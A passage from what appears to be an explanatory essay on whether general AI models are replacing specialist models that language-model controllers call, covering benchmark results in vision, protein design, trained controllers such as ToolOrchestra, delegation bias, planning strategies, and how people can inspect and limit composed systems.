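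*DetPO* (2026) reports a larger lead on 20 varied collections of images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.4 out of 100 with automatically optimized prompts, while the best specialist scored 17.2. That specialist received only the names of the objects, but specialists that could also use example pictures scored even lower. Both scores are low. Detectors still perform poorly on objects unlike those in their training data, and general models now perform somewhat better.

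For segmentation and depth, the best evidence for Barnett's view comes from Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of vision data into its training and called the result Vision Banana. The model outputs its answers as pictures. For example, a user can ask it to paint every skateboard pure yellow, and ordinary software then collects the yellow pixels.

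Depth takes a cleverer code, because distances have no upper limit and colors do. With the settings Gabeur and colleagues chose, a point *d* meters away gets a color at position

f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

on a scale that runs from black at 0 to white at 1. A point 1 meter away sits at 0.17, one at 10 meters sits at 0.75, and one at 100 meters sits at 0.99. The first 10 meters therefore use three quarters of the scale, which suits a robot that has to pick things up. Software runs the formula backward to recover the distances.

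Vision Banana scored 69.9 on segmenting street scenes, against 65.2 for SAM 3, a leading segmentation specialist. On estimating depth, it averaged 92.9% over four collections of images, against 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. That lead depends on one collection of indoor scenes. On the other three, Depth Anything 3 averages 94.4% and Vision Banana 93.3%, so it's fairer to call the depth result a tie.

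Specialists kept a clear advantage on the kind of data they had trained on. A model trained on those same street scenes scored 84.2, and SAM 3 beat Vision Banana 54.1 to 47.5 on a test drawn from SAM 3's own dataset. On that last test, Vision Banana also had help from a Gemini model, which first checked whether the object was in the picture because Gabeur and colleagues hadn't trained Vision Banana to return an empty answer.

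This is close to Barnett's recipe, in which a developer trains one broad model and adapts it with a little extra data. Vision Banana also kept its original skill at making pictures, which human judges liked about as much as Nano Banana Pro's. Adaptation may not always preserve a model's original skills so well. SenseNova-Vision, the general model described in *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation* (2026), handles detection, segmentation and depth, but it scored 79.0 on a test of image understanding, compared with 83.3 for the general model Bagel.

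Without the extra training, the results are more mixed. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) compared 20 models in September 2026 on 500 images from each of 11 public tests. They gave the image generators only a written instruction. The table shows the best specialist and the best general model on five of the tests, excluding models the researchers knew had trained on the task or the test.

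| Test | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in indoor scenes (error, lower is better) | Depth Anything V2: 4.5 | GPT-Image-2: 11.2 |
| Segmenting an object from a description | SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL: 76.1 | Nano Banana Pro: 70.7 |
| Segmenting an object that takes reasoning to identify | SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL: 62.5 | Nano Banana 2: 70.3 |
| Segmenting manga drawings | SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL: 18.0 | Nano Banana Pro: 55.9 |
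| Counting objects (average error, lower is better) | CountGD++: 16.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 4.4 |

General models did best when the request was hard to understand or the picture was unusual, while specialists did best at precise measurement on ordinary photos. One image generator, Qwen-Edit, came close to the specialist depth models with an error of 5.6, but its training had included depth examples.

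The specialist in the three segmentation rows is a small system like HuggingGPT, in which a Qwen language model interprets the request and directs SAM 3. So in two of the three rows, a single model beat a controller with a tool. A better controller might have changed those results. SAM 3's developers paired it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gabeur and colleagues list that pair at 77.0 on the reasoning test, compared with 70.3 for Nano Banana 2, although the two scores come from different setups.

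Three current chat models all had a lower average error than the counting specialist. This matters for the systems of 2023, which had to call a detector to count muffins or zebras. Di and colleagues attribute the specialist's poor result to objects that weren't in its training data. But chat models sometimes miscount crowded scenes badly. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, Nano Banana 2, which puts a red dot on each object, did better than any of the three chat models.

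Speed is the specialists' most secure advantage. On the same type of chip, the specialist Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute, while the general model Qwen-Edit processed 1.5 and used about 18 times as much memory.

### Adding specialists to a strong model

A general model can be worse than a specialist at outlining objects and still answer most people's questions well without one. Researchers can find out what the specialist contributes by running the same general model with and without it.

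*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra and seven other models. Five of its nine tools examine pictures, including an object detector, a text reader and a depth estimator. Three others search the web, and one writes and runs code. The controller requests a task such as locating cabinets, and a developer can use SAM 3 or another detector to carry it out without changing how the controller makes the request. Each output gets a name that later calls can use, an idea the researchers trace partly to HuggingGPT's placeholders.

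With these tools, Astra improved on all 22 tests, and its average rose from 60.3 to 70.2. Sorting the tests by type shows where the ten points came from:

| Type of question | Astra alone | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and counting objects | 40.5 | 51.9 | 11.4 |
| Researching something shown in a picture | 47.6 | 62.6 | 15.0 |
| General questions about pictures | 76.9 | 84.4 | 7.5 |
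| Spatial reasoning | 75.2 | 80.4 | 5.2 |

The largest gain came on questions that require looking things up, where much of the help comes from the web. A search engine isn't a specialist model in HuggingGPT's sense, and better vision wouldn't let a model read a web page it hasn't seen. So the ten points overstate how much Astra depends on other models.

The detection gains are better evidence for specialists. On one test of drawing boxes around objects, Astra scored 10.6 alone and 36.0 with the tools. On the two counting tests, the tools added only 4.4 and 2.1 points. Without a detector's help, Astra counts objects about as well but is much worse at locating them precisely.

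The tools do more than give the model extra chances to think, because extra reasoning can't recover detail that the model missed in the picture. Zhou and colleagues compared the tools with extra reasoning, using the weaker GPT-6 Luna. The model averaged 48.0 alone at its highest reasoning setting, at a cost of $3.17 per thousand questions. With the tools, at a medium setting, it averaged 56.5 and cost $0.92, not counting the cost of running the tools.

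A separate group found a smaller effect. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol specialist models for locating objects, outlining them, measuring depth and judging which way they face. Sol's average score on five benchmarks rose from 62.0 to 68.1. Most of the gain came from a benchmark the researchers built themselves. They used specialist models to filter its questions, which probably favors systems with similar tools. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose only from about 65.3 to 66.9, and on one set of questions Sol did worse with the tools.

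Weaker models gained far more. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, went from 35.7 to 56.7 with the same tools. The researchers then tried to teach it to answer without the tools. They first trained it to use the tools well and collected the runs in which it answered correctly. They rewrote each run as a chain of reasoning with the tools' measurements put into words, then trained the model to produce that reasoning from the picture alone.

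After training, the model averaged 62.9 without tools, more than it had scored with them before. On MindCube, one of the spatial tests, it scored 73.8 without tools, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 72.1 with them. This is a small example of the replacement view, since a general model absorbed much of what the specialists could do. But it could do so only because the specialists could supply the measurements. The specialists also remained useful after training, when giving the model its tools back raised its average to 73.2.

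Bad tools can make a model less accurate. *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025) reports that vision tools improved very small models by more than 9% on some tests, but the benefit shrank as models grew, and a tool's output sometimes led a model to abandon a correct answer. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) found that a small model measuring distances in 3D scenes did worse with a weak detector than with no tool. Most of the remaining error came from the detectors, and very little from how the model arranged its calls. A controller with a mediocre tool library may therefore do better by ignoring it. *ToolVision* (2026) describes a way to train models to be selective, by rewarding tool use only on questions where tools clearly help.

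### Designing proteins

General models train on enormous numbers of pictures, so they are more likely to replace specialists in vision than in protein work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a structure predictor such as ESMFold calculates that shape from the chain. Other specialists work in the opposite direction. RFdiffusion3 proposes a new shape, and ProteinMPNN proposes a chain that should fold into it. These models take in and produce sequences and atomic coordinates, which are very different from conversation.

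In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude used specialist models to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a larger target. Many medicines work this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, designing binders has historically taken a specialist weeks or months for each target.

Accounts differ on who chose the models. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, writes that Claude decided for itself which specialist models to install and run. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, emphasizes the prompt of about 30,000 tokens, which covered which tools to use and when, what tends to go wrong, how to filter the designs and which scores to trust. Both accounts can be true, since Claude made the choices during the run and the prompt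 gave it the kind of guidance an experienced colleague would give. HuggingGPT, by contrast, had to choose models from short and often poor descriptions.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. One of the 16 targets clumped together and gave no usable result. Claude's designs included working binders for 14 of the other 15. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their target. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, quotes Adaptyv's figure that 95% of the designs could be produced, which matched the best result from a competition with hundreds of expert designers.

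These are excellent results for the composed system, but they don't show how much Claude contributed. Horsman thinks Claude hadn't learned any new protein physics and got its results by directing models that protein designers already use routinely. The work also took 12,500 hours on H100 chips, so it wasn't cheap. The results lack an obvious comparison with the same specialists run by a simple script, with no language model making decisions.

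*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) includes a comparison of that kind, but it uses computed scores and no laboratory tests. With an agent setting its inputs, the design model BoltzGen scored 0.575 on one estimate of how well its binders would attach, compared with 0.577 without the agent. The agent did make the designs more varied. One likely reason it didn't help more is that an agent can influence a design model only through the inputs the model accepts. The paper's own model, Prompteina, accepts more detailed requests, such as how large the contact area should be, and its agent-guided designs scored higher than BoltzGen's.

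So the specialist can do most of the physical work while the controller adds convenience, variety and checking. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) offers similar evidence. In its tests, the stronger agents differed from the weaker ones less in which tools they picked than in how well they kept track of the right design and checked it against the request before submitting it.

In an earlier project called the Virtual Lab, language models took on the roles of a lead scientist, several specialists and a critic. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes how they combined the protein model ESM, the structure predictor AlphaFold-Multimer and the modeling program Rosetta to alter four known nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Laboratory tests of 92 altered versions found one that could newly bind to two recent variants of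 the virus and another that could newly bind to one of them. The language models chose this pipeline themselves, but they again needed models trained on proteins to judge the mutations.

Language models know a lot about proteins. *VibeProteinBench* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, asked to design a potassium channel without tools, recalled the short sequence of amino acids that lets potassium through. That is textbook knowledge, and working out whether a new chain will fold as intended takes much more. A future general model could train on protein structures as well as text, much as general models came to train on pictures. The protein models are specialists only by comparison with models like Claude, and are quite general within their own field, since ESMFold accepts practically any chain of amino acids.

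### Several makers' models in one product

Claude ran the protein work inside Claude Science, an Anthropic product. It directed models from other organizations: RFdiffusion3 from the University of Washington, ESMFold from Meta, and PXDesign and Protenix from ByteDance. This setup is much closer to HuggingGPT than OpenAI's 2023 voice feature and the Anthropic tool that lets a fast model consult a stronger one were, because a single company supplied every model in each of the latter two.

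It also differs from HuggingGPT in ways that probably explain its success. Its controller is far better, its library is small and well documented, and experts wrote instructions for using the tools. One product for scientists is weak evidence about the rest of the market, where most requests involve text, code and images that a general model can handle itself. It doesn't establish Drexler's 2026 claim that systems with many components have become dominant.

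### Specialists for other data and specialists that cost less

A controller may call another model because that model handles data the controller can't, as RFdiffusion3 does. It may also call one to do the same work more cheaply, such as a small language model tuned for translation. ToolOrchestra also lowers cost, by having a small controller decide when to call larger language models. Using "specialists" for models called for either reason makes it harder to judge the claim that general models will replace them.

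Barnett expected cheaper language models to be the specialists that survive. Their advantage is price rather than ability, so better general models don't threaten them much. A fall in the price of running general models would threaten them, as would the trouble of maintaining a separate model for each job.

Vision specialists are moving from one group to the other. In early 2023 they handled data that ChatGPT couldn't take in. Now a general model can caption a photo, count what is in it and, with some extra training, estimate depth about as well as a specialist. Specialists still have an advantage in speed and in drawing tight boxes around many objects. Depth Anything V2 processes 828 images a minute, fast enough for video with a low frame rate, while Qwen-Edit needs about 40 seconds for each frame.

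Protein models still clearly belong to the group that handles other kinds of data. A general model trained to produce protein structures would compete with specialists that are free to download, and it would probably cost more to run. Anthropic's campaign used 12,500 chip-hours even with the small models.

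## Which choices the model makes, and how well it makes them

When Claude designed proteins, people had already picked a small set of tools and written long instructions for using them. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT had more to decide and less help. Both models were controllers, but the two systems divided the work very differently between the model, its developers and ordinary software. The table shows who makes each of eight decisions in three systems: a pipeline that a developer builds by hand, such as the app that captions every photo and reads the caption aloud; HuggingGPT; and ToolOrchestra, which trains a small model to direct larger ones.

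| Decision | Hand-built pipeline | HuggingGPT | ToolOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are in the catalogue | Developer | People who upload to Hugging Face, and the developers who connect their models | Developers |
| Which types of task exist | Developer | Developers, in a list of 24 | Developers, loosely, through the tools they supply |
| Which models make the shortlist | Developer | Software, by task type and downloads | Nobody; the prompt lists every available tool |
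| How to split up the request | Developer | ChatGPT | The controller |
| Which model does each task | Developer | ChatGPT, from the shortlist | The controller |
| In what order the models run | Developer | ChatGPT, before any model runs | The controller, one step at a time |
| When to stop | Developer | Software, after one pass | The test environment, which signals the end of the task, or a 50-turn limit |
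| How to merge the results | Developer | ChatGPT | The controller |

People choose the catalogue in all three systems. HuggingGPT and ToolOrchestra differ most in how they order the work. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT fixes the order in advance, while ToolOrchestra's controller gets each result before it chooses the next call.

### Training a controller to choose

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to choose and call other models. The resulting controller, Orchestrator-8B, relies on both this training and its prompt.

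The controller works in a loop much like MM-REACT's, for up to 50 turns. Its tools include web search, local document search, a code interpreter and other language models. In the main tests, those models were two math specialists, a coding specialist and several general models, the strongest of which was GPT-5. A small controller can therefore pass a hard question to a much more capable model.

HuggingGPT had to rely on developers' descriptions of their own models, which were often too generous. Su and colleagues instead ran each language model on ten sample tasks, then had another language model write the description from the tasks, attempts and outcomes. The description of Qwen3-32B lists mathematics and biology as strengths and exact chemical names as a weakness. Ten tasks are little evidence for such specific judgments, but the description is at least based on what the model did. Drexler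 had wanted measurements of how well each service performs each task, which this method approximates with little testing.

Su and colleagues trained the controller with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. Some of the tasks came from an existing collection of questions. For the rest, a language model generated databases, tools and about 4,000 tasks in ten areas, such as railways, restaurants and medicine. Su and colleagues dropped any task that language models failed eight times in a row, and any that needed no action. They also changed the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the controller wouldn't learn one fixed pattern of choices.

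A wrong answer earns a reward of 0, however cheap it was. For a right answer, the reward is a weighted sum:

R = p₁m₁ + … + pₙmₙ + p(correct) × c + p(cost) × k + p(speed) × s

Here *m₁* to *mₙ* count the calls to each of the *n* tools, *c* is 1 for a right answer, *k* is minus the money spent, and *s* is minus the time taken. The weights *p* run from 0 to 1 and represent how much the user cares about each item. Before adding anything up, the software rescales each item across all the attempts at the same task:

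(value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The best attempt on each item therefore gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

In an invented example, a user weights correctness at 1 and both cost and the use of local search at 0.5, and doesn't mind waiting. The controller makes three attempts.

| Attempt | Answer | Local searches | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2 | 6 cents | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.65 |
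| B | Right | 0 | 22 cents | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| C | Wrong | 4 | 2 cents | 0 |

Attempt A gets 0.5 for local search because 2 is halfway between 0 and 4. It gets 0.8 for cost because it cost 16 cents less than the most expensive attempt, and the cheapest cost 20 cents less. The training method compares each reward with the group's average, here about 0.88, and pushes the controller strongly toward A's choices, slightly toward B's and away from C's. If the reward had depended only on correctness, A and B would have received the same reward.

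One weakness of the formula is that it gives credit for calling preferred tools but never subtracts any for calling unwanted ones, because no weight can be negative. For example, one of the paper's sample users has confidential files on a company server and wants to avoid outside services as far as possible. This user's weights are 1 for local search and for two models the company can run itself, and 0 for everything else, including web search. A correct attempt that sends part of a confidential file to a web search still gets its credit for local searches. It also gets more credit for searching locally more often, whether or not the extra searches help.

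This training scores a whole attempt rather than each step, which resembles what worried Richard Ngo about overseers. But the attempts last minutes, and Ngo had in mind plans that run for months. The reward also penalizes the use of money and time, which is close to Drexler's advice to penalize an agent for using extra resources. Su and colleagues wanted cheaper answers rather than a safer controller, though, and a user can remove the penalty by setting the weights on money and time to 0.

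### What the training added

The main result comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of roughly PhD-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Su and colleagues used only the questions without images and published these scores in November 2025. "Basic tools" are search, code and similar functions, and "all tools" adds the other language models. Cost and time are averages over this test and FRAMES, whose questions each require information from several Wikipedia articles.

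| Controller | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 4.7% | 1.3 cents | 2.2 min |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 30.6% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5 | All | 21.2% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Orchestrator-8B | All | 37.1% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 by two points, a small lead reported without a margin of error. The saving is more impressive, as Orchestrator-8B cost less than a third as much to run. It led by similar amounts on the other two tests, scoring 76.3% to GPT-5's 74.0% on FRAMES and 80.2% to 77.7% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. However, OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a figure Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

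The results don't show what each part of the reward contributes, because Orchestrator-8B wasn't retrained with parts of it removed. The closest comparison is with the untrained Qwen3-8B using the same tools. Access to other language models raised its score from 4.7% to 30.6%. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Most of Orchestrator-8B's ability on these questions therefore comes from the models it calls, and training mostly taught it to use them at lower cost.

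Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the cost reward from another trained controller in *E3-ORCH*. When they removed the reward from training, scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, depending on the type of task, but the amount of text the called models produced, weighted by its price, rose by between 24% and 82%. A controller apparently needs a reward for saving money, and that reward needn't make it less accurate.

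Su and colleagues also gave Orchestrator-8B a set of language models it hadn't met in training, with new descriptions. It scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 17.8% for the best untrained controller with the same set. This is good evidence that it learned to use descriptions instead of memorizing names. But the new set didn't include GPT-5, and Orchestrator-8B scored 15 points lower than it had with the original set. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models in the new set, scored 19.8% by itself with basic tools.

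These scores are now mostly of historical interest. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis lists Humanity's Last Exam among the legacy evaluations on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index. GPT-5 is also well behind GPT-6 Astra. In late 2025, an 8-billion-parameter controller could match the strongest model it called, but that doesn't establish that it would add anything to today's strongest models.

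Orchestrator-8B called general models much more often than specialists, which bears on whether general models will replace specialists. For each task, it called GPT-5 1.6 times on average, GPT-5-mini 1.7 times and the general model Qwen3-32B 1.3 times. It called the coding specialist 0.2 times and the two math specialists about 0.1 times combined, even though training had rewarded it for right answers at a low price. The math specialists were older than the best general models available, so newer specialists might have done better. On these text tasks, though, Orchestrator-8B saved money by calling cheaper general models, as Barnett's argument about cost would suggest.

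### Whether controllers choose on merit

Before training their own controller, Su and colleagues tried prompting existing models to do the same job. They gave 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam to GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, each with a choice of four models to call: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B and a coding specialist. They asked both for the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 73% of the time. GPT-5 called either GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time, and across the three main tests it called GPT-5-mini about twice as often as GPT-5.

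Su and colleagues find that models are biased toward calling models from their own family and toward calling the strongest model regardless of cost. GPT-5 chose badly, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam dropped from 35.1% to 21.2% once it could call other models.

It is less clear that the controller chose GPT-5-mini because the two models belong to the same family. GPT-5-mini was cheap and probably better than the open models on the list. A controller instructed to save money could reasonably pick it and then fail to detect that a question was too hard for it. Claude Opus 4.1, which had no models from its own family to choose from in the main tests, called GPT-5 about 6 times per task and GPT-5-mini hardly ever.

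*DecisionBench* looks at the same problem with newer models. *DecisionBench* (2026) let controllers delegate work within a pool of 11 models and counted how often they chose one from their own maker. If a company has *k* models in a pool of *N*, one of which is the controller, a random choice would pick a relative with probability

(k − 1) / (N − 1).

When a company has three models, each would choose a relative (another model from the same company) 2/10 of the time, or 20%, by chance. GPT-5.5 chose relatives 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, but it made only 52 delegations. Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 594 delegations each, chose relatives about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic's models were close to chance, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was below it, at 0.70 times.

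The results for the two Google models go in opposite directions, which would be odd if the cause were loyalty to Google. A simpler explanation is that Gemini-3-Flash could call a stronger Google model and Gemini-3.1-Pro couldn't. Controllers from other companies also sent Google's and Anthropic's models more than their share of the work, so these models may have been good choices. The choices shouldn't be judged against chance, because they ought to depend on the models' quality.

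When language models grade answers, they often seem to prefer their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of this effect and found that uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of it on average. On hard questions, an unsure grader may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random, which looks like favoritism. Grading differs from delegating, so the figure doesn't apply to controllers. But showing bias in delegation also requires comparing the controller's choice with the model that would have done the job best, and *DecisionBench*'s ratio doesn't do this.

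There is stronger evidence that the controller favors well-known models. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025) ran JARVIS, the public code for HuggingGPT, with five image-captioning models to choose from. The controller picked the same one, ViT-GPT2, for every captioning request. Across types of task, it usually picked the model with the most likes on Hugging Face. It still made poor choices when the likes were removed from the descriptions, apparently because it relied on what its training text had said about the models. That would put any specialist too new or obscure to appear in the text at a disadvantage, even if it was the best one available.

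How the controller chooses models matters for the view that HuggingGPT is a small version of CAIS. A large collection of services improves when better services replace worse ones, and HuggingGPT uses a better model only if the controller picks it. A prompted controller's choice can depend on a model's name, popularity or maker, even when nobody has written a description designed to attract calls. Choosing on merit seems to require either measurements of each model or training that rewards good choices.

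E3-ORCH's controller chooses between two profiles that list a model's abilities, price and tools but not its name. During training, the share of calls to the cheaper model rose from 59% to 75% on a set of math problems. On ALFWorld, a test of household tasks in a simulated home, it fell from 55% to 32%. A controller that always favored the cheaper or the stronger model wouldn't shift in opposite directions on the two tests. However, the controller had only two profiles to choose from, and the results don't separate the effect of hiding the names from the effect of training.

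### Choosing more than a model

Two other systems from 2026 give the controller decisions that don't fit neatly into the table. In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with only 4 billion parameters to answer questions about pictures. For each call, the controller chooses a specialist model and a "skill", a packaged procedure for a job such as counting objects or reading charts. It also decides whether it needs help and, within a limit of four turns, when to stop and answer, whereas HuggingGPT leaves the decision to stop to software.

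The models MAESTRO calls are also more like HuggingGPT's than ToolOrchestra's are. There are five, each with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, including one for charts and one for medical images. Over ten tests, MAESTRO averaged 70.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 69.3%. Before the controller was trained, letting it choose models lowered the average to 52.7%, from 54.7% for answering directly.

People can add models after a controller is trained. Wu's team added two models and four skills to MAESTRO without retraining the controller, and its average score on four further tests rose from 52.7% to 59.5%. The team had chosen the new skills to suit those tests, so additions that match the tests less closely might help less.

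In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the controller builds each helper for the task at hand instead of choosing from a catalogue of ready-made ones. It writes an instruction, selects which earlier results to pass on, and picks the tools and the model. It can't do the work itself, because its only actions are to delegate and to finish. This is much like Drexler's role architecture, except that a model defines the roles.

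Helpers did slightly better in one test when the controller selected the background information they received. Ruan and colleagues compared three policies on 50 questions from GAIA, a set of practical research tasks for AI assistants. Going by the scores at each level of difficulty, helpers got 46 questions right with selected background, 42 with only an instruction, and 42 with everything the controller had. (The paper's overall averages, 96%, 86% and 84%, don't quite match these scores, which imply 92%, 84% and 84%.) Four questions is a small difference, but it makes sense that too much background could hurt as well as too little.

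Letting the controller choose among models was less useful. When every helper was Gemini-3-Flash, AOrchestra answered 80.0% of GAIA's questions correctly at an average cost of $0.79. When the controller could choose from a mix of models, accuracy fell to 72.1% and the cost fell only to $0.70. Ruan and colleagues then had another model study some trial runs and rewrite the controller's instructions, which raised accuracy to 75.2% and cut the cost to $0.57. Even so, always using the best model was more accurate than letting the controller choose.

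The quality of the controller made a larger difference than any of these settings. Accuracy was 57.0% when the small Qwen3-8B was the controller and Gemini-3-Flash still did the delegated work. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 examples of good delegation raised accuracy to 68.5%. It also nearly doubled the cost, from $0.36 to $0.68, because the controller made more attempts at each task. ToolOrchestra started from the same model, but its training made answers cheaper, probably because its reward, unlike imitation, took cost into account.

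### Planning everything first or one step at a time

Shen and colleagues designed HuggingGPT to plan all the tasks before running any of them, partly to make fewer calls to the language model, but they didn't compare this with planning step by step.

Some of the same researchers soon built a more careful test of planning. *TaskBench* (2023) represents the available tools as a graph, written

G = {T, D},

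where *T* is the set of tools and *D* is a set of dependencies. A pair (a, b) in *D* means that tool *a* depends on tool *b*. If *a* draws a picture from a stick figure and *b* is the pose detector, then (a, b) belongs in *D*. A graph like this can capture requests whose steps branch and rejoin, which a list of tools sorted by category can't. It still left open how much a controller loses by planning before it has any results.

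Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentOrch*. Their team, based at the University of North Carolina and the automation company Workato, is different from E3-ORCH's. They took 650 office procedures that ran on Workato's platform and used services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce, and created 3,220 cases with different inputs and conditions. For each procedure, a model gets a list of 64 tools and a written description with the requirements out of order.

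In the plan-first version, the model writes one complete workflow without the actual inputs, and ordinary software then applies it to every case of the procedure. The workflow can contain branches and loops, so it is closer to ViperGPT's programs than to HuggingGPT's task list. In the step-by-step version, the model handles each case separately and gets the result of each action before choosing the next.

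Half of the main score depends on following the procedure, with the right tools, order and inputs. The other half depends on whether the run made the required changes and no others. Order counts because, in an office, paying an invoice before somebody approves it is a mistake even if the approval arrives later. Here are four of the 31 models:

| Model | Plan first | Step by step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
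| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 40.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking | 51.8% | 66.9% | 15.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 points |

Every model did better when it planned step by step than when it planned everything first. GPT-3.5, from the same generation as the models that ran HuggingGPT, was extremely bad at planning everything first. Many of the test's workflows are more intricate than HuggingGPT's plans, and the gap between the two methods was smaller on simpler workflows. Averaged over the models, it was 26 points for workflows with one or two tool calls and 38 points for those with six or more.

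Liu and colleagues emphasize that the gap between planning first and working step by step narrowed by about 79% from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 5 Thinking. On their stricter measure, both approaches improved considerably, but the gap narrowed only from about 26 percentage points to 23. This measure counts a case as correct only if both the changes and the final output are right, and it ignores the steps in between. GPT-3.5 scored 4.3% when planning first and 30.1% when working step by step, while Claude Opus 5 Thinking scored 32.3% and 55.3%.

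Shen and colleagues were right that planning in advance takes fewer calls. Claude Opus 5 Thinking needed 650 calls to plan all the procedures in advance and 11,964 to work through the cases step by step. But the plan-first calls were longer, so the step-by-step version produced only about 1.4 times as much text. Part of the saving comes from using each workflow for about five cases. HuggingGPT makes a new plan for every request, so it would save less.

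Many workflows failed before they could do anything. When GPT-3.5 planned first, 75% of cases produced no run that could be scored, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 Thinking. Almost no cases failed this way when either model worked step by step. Liu and colleagues tried to repair bad workflows by running them, giving the model a record of each run, and having it write a new version. After three rounds, the main score had risen by an average of 6.2 points across eight models. It rose by nearly the same amount on cases that weren't used for feedback.

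Most of this gain doesn't seem to depend on the model learning what happens when its plan runs on real data. In the three models that Liu and colleagues examined more closely, 92.6% of the gain came from workflows that had been invalid to begin with. Software can find this kind of error without running the workflow, for instance when a step refers to a result that no earlier step produces. Giving the models only the errors from such a check recovered 4.0 of the 5.3 points that the full method had gained, or 75.5%. The share ranged from 50% to 86% among the three models.

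Checking that a plan can run before running it takes little compute, and a system like HuggingGPT could easily include such a check. It would probably help HuggingGPT less than it helped here, because most of HuggingGPT's plans could already run, whether or not they suited the request. The check would not detect, for example, that a plan used the wrong photo.

AgentOrch has a narrower scope than the systems in the table. Its tools are ordinary office software, so it doesn't test how well a model chooses among other models. Its procedures are also fixed in advance, and Liu and colleagues say planning first is most practical for work like this, which repeats with different inputs. But finding out why a photo looks odd has no standard procedure, and the first result may change what is worth doing next.

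E3-ORCH's controller takes a middle course by setting one intermediate goal, writing a short plan for reaching it, and running that plan before setting another goal. Independent steps run at the same time, as in HuggingGPT. Between 17% and 40% of its calls to other models overlapped, while the systems it was compared with ran none in parallel. If a pose detector found nobody in the photo, this kind of controller could make finding a better photo its next goal.

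## Whether people can inspect and limit the composed system

Test scores measure how well a controller chooses and orders its tools, but Drexler recommended services because he thought people could understand and restrict a system of separate parts more easily than a single opaque agent. He wrote mostly about restrictions that developers would set. In HuggingGPT and ToolOrchestra, a language model decides much of what passes between the parts, so some of those restrictions now depend on the model.

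### Limits on what each part receives

Drexler accepted that neural networks are opaque and may stay that way. He argued that people can still control what goes into a network, even if they can't follow what happens inside it. A component can't pass on information it never had, even if it encodes its messages in ways people can't read.

In HuggingGPT's pose request, the drawing model couldn't copy the boy's face because it never received the photo, which people can know without studying the model's weights. This kind of limit still applies when a language model composes the system, because each specialist receives only what ordinary software passes to it.

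ChatGPT decides which file goes to which model, and it once sent an original photo where the user wanted an outline drawing. That mistake only produced the wrong picture, but with a medical scan it could send private data to a model on somebody else's computer. Developers can prevent this with a fixed rule in the software that applies whatever ChatGPT writes, such as one that keeps files marked confidential on the company's own machines.

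Drexler also expected components to lack skills that their jobs didn't require. Extra abilities cost money to train and run, so a cost-conscious developer will leave them out. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. This reasoning fits HuggingGPT's pose detector, but it no longer holds up well for translation, since a general model can translate a letter and then suggest a driving route. When such a model fills a narrow role, its developer can withhold information and tools from it but can't assume that it lacks skills outside that role.

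If developers train a system with access to an efficient tool for some job, training puts little pressure on the system to develop that ability itself. The system then has to call the tool to do the job, and people can observe the call. HuggingGPT had this property by accident. ChatGPT couldn't take in images, so whenever the system examined a photo, there was a record of which model it used and what that model returned. Replacing the specialists with a current general model removes this part of the record, because the general model can examine the photo itself.

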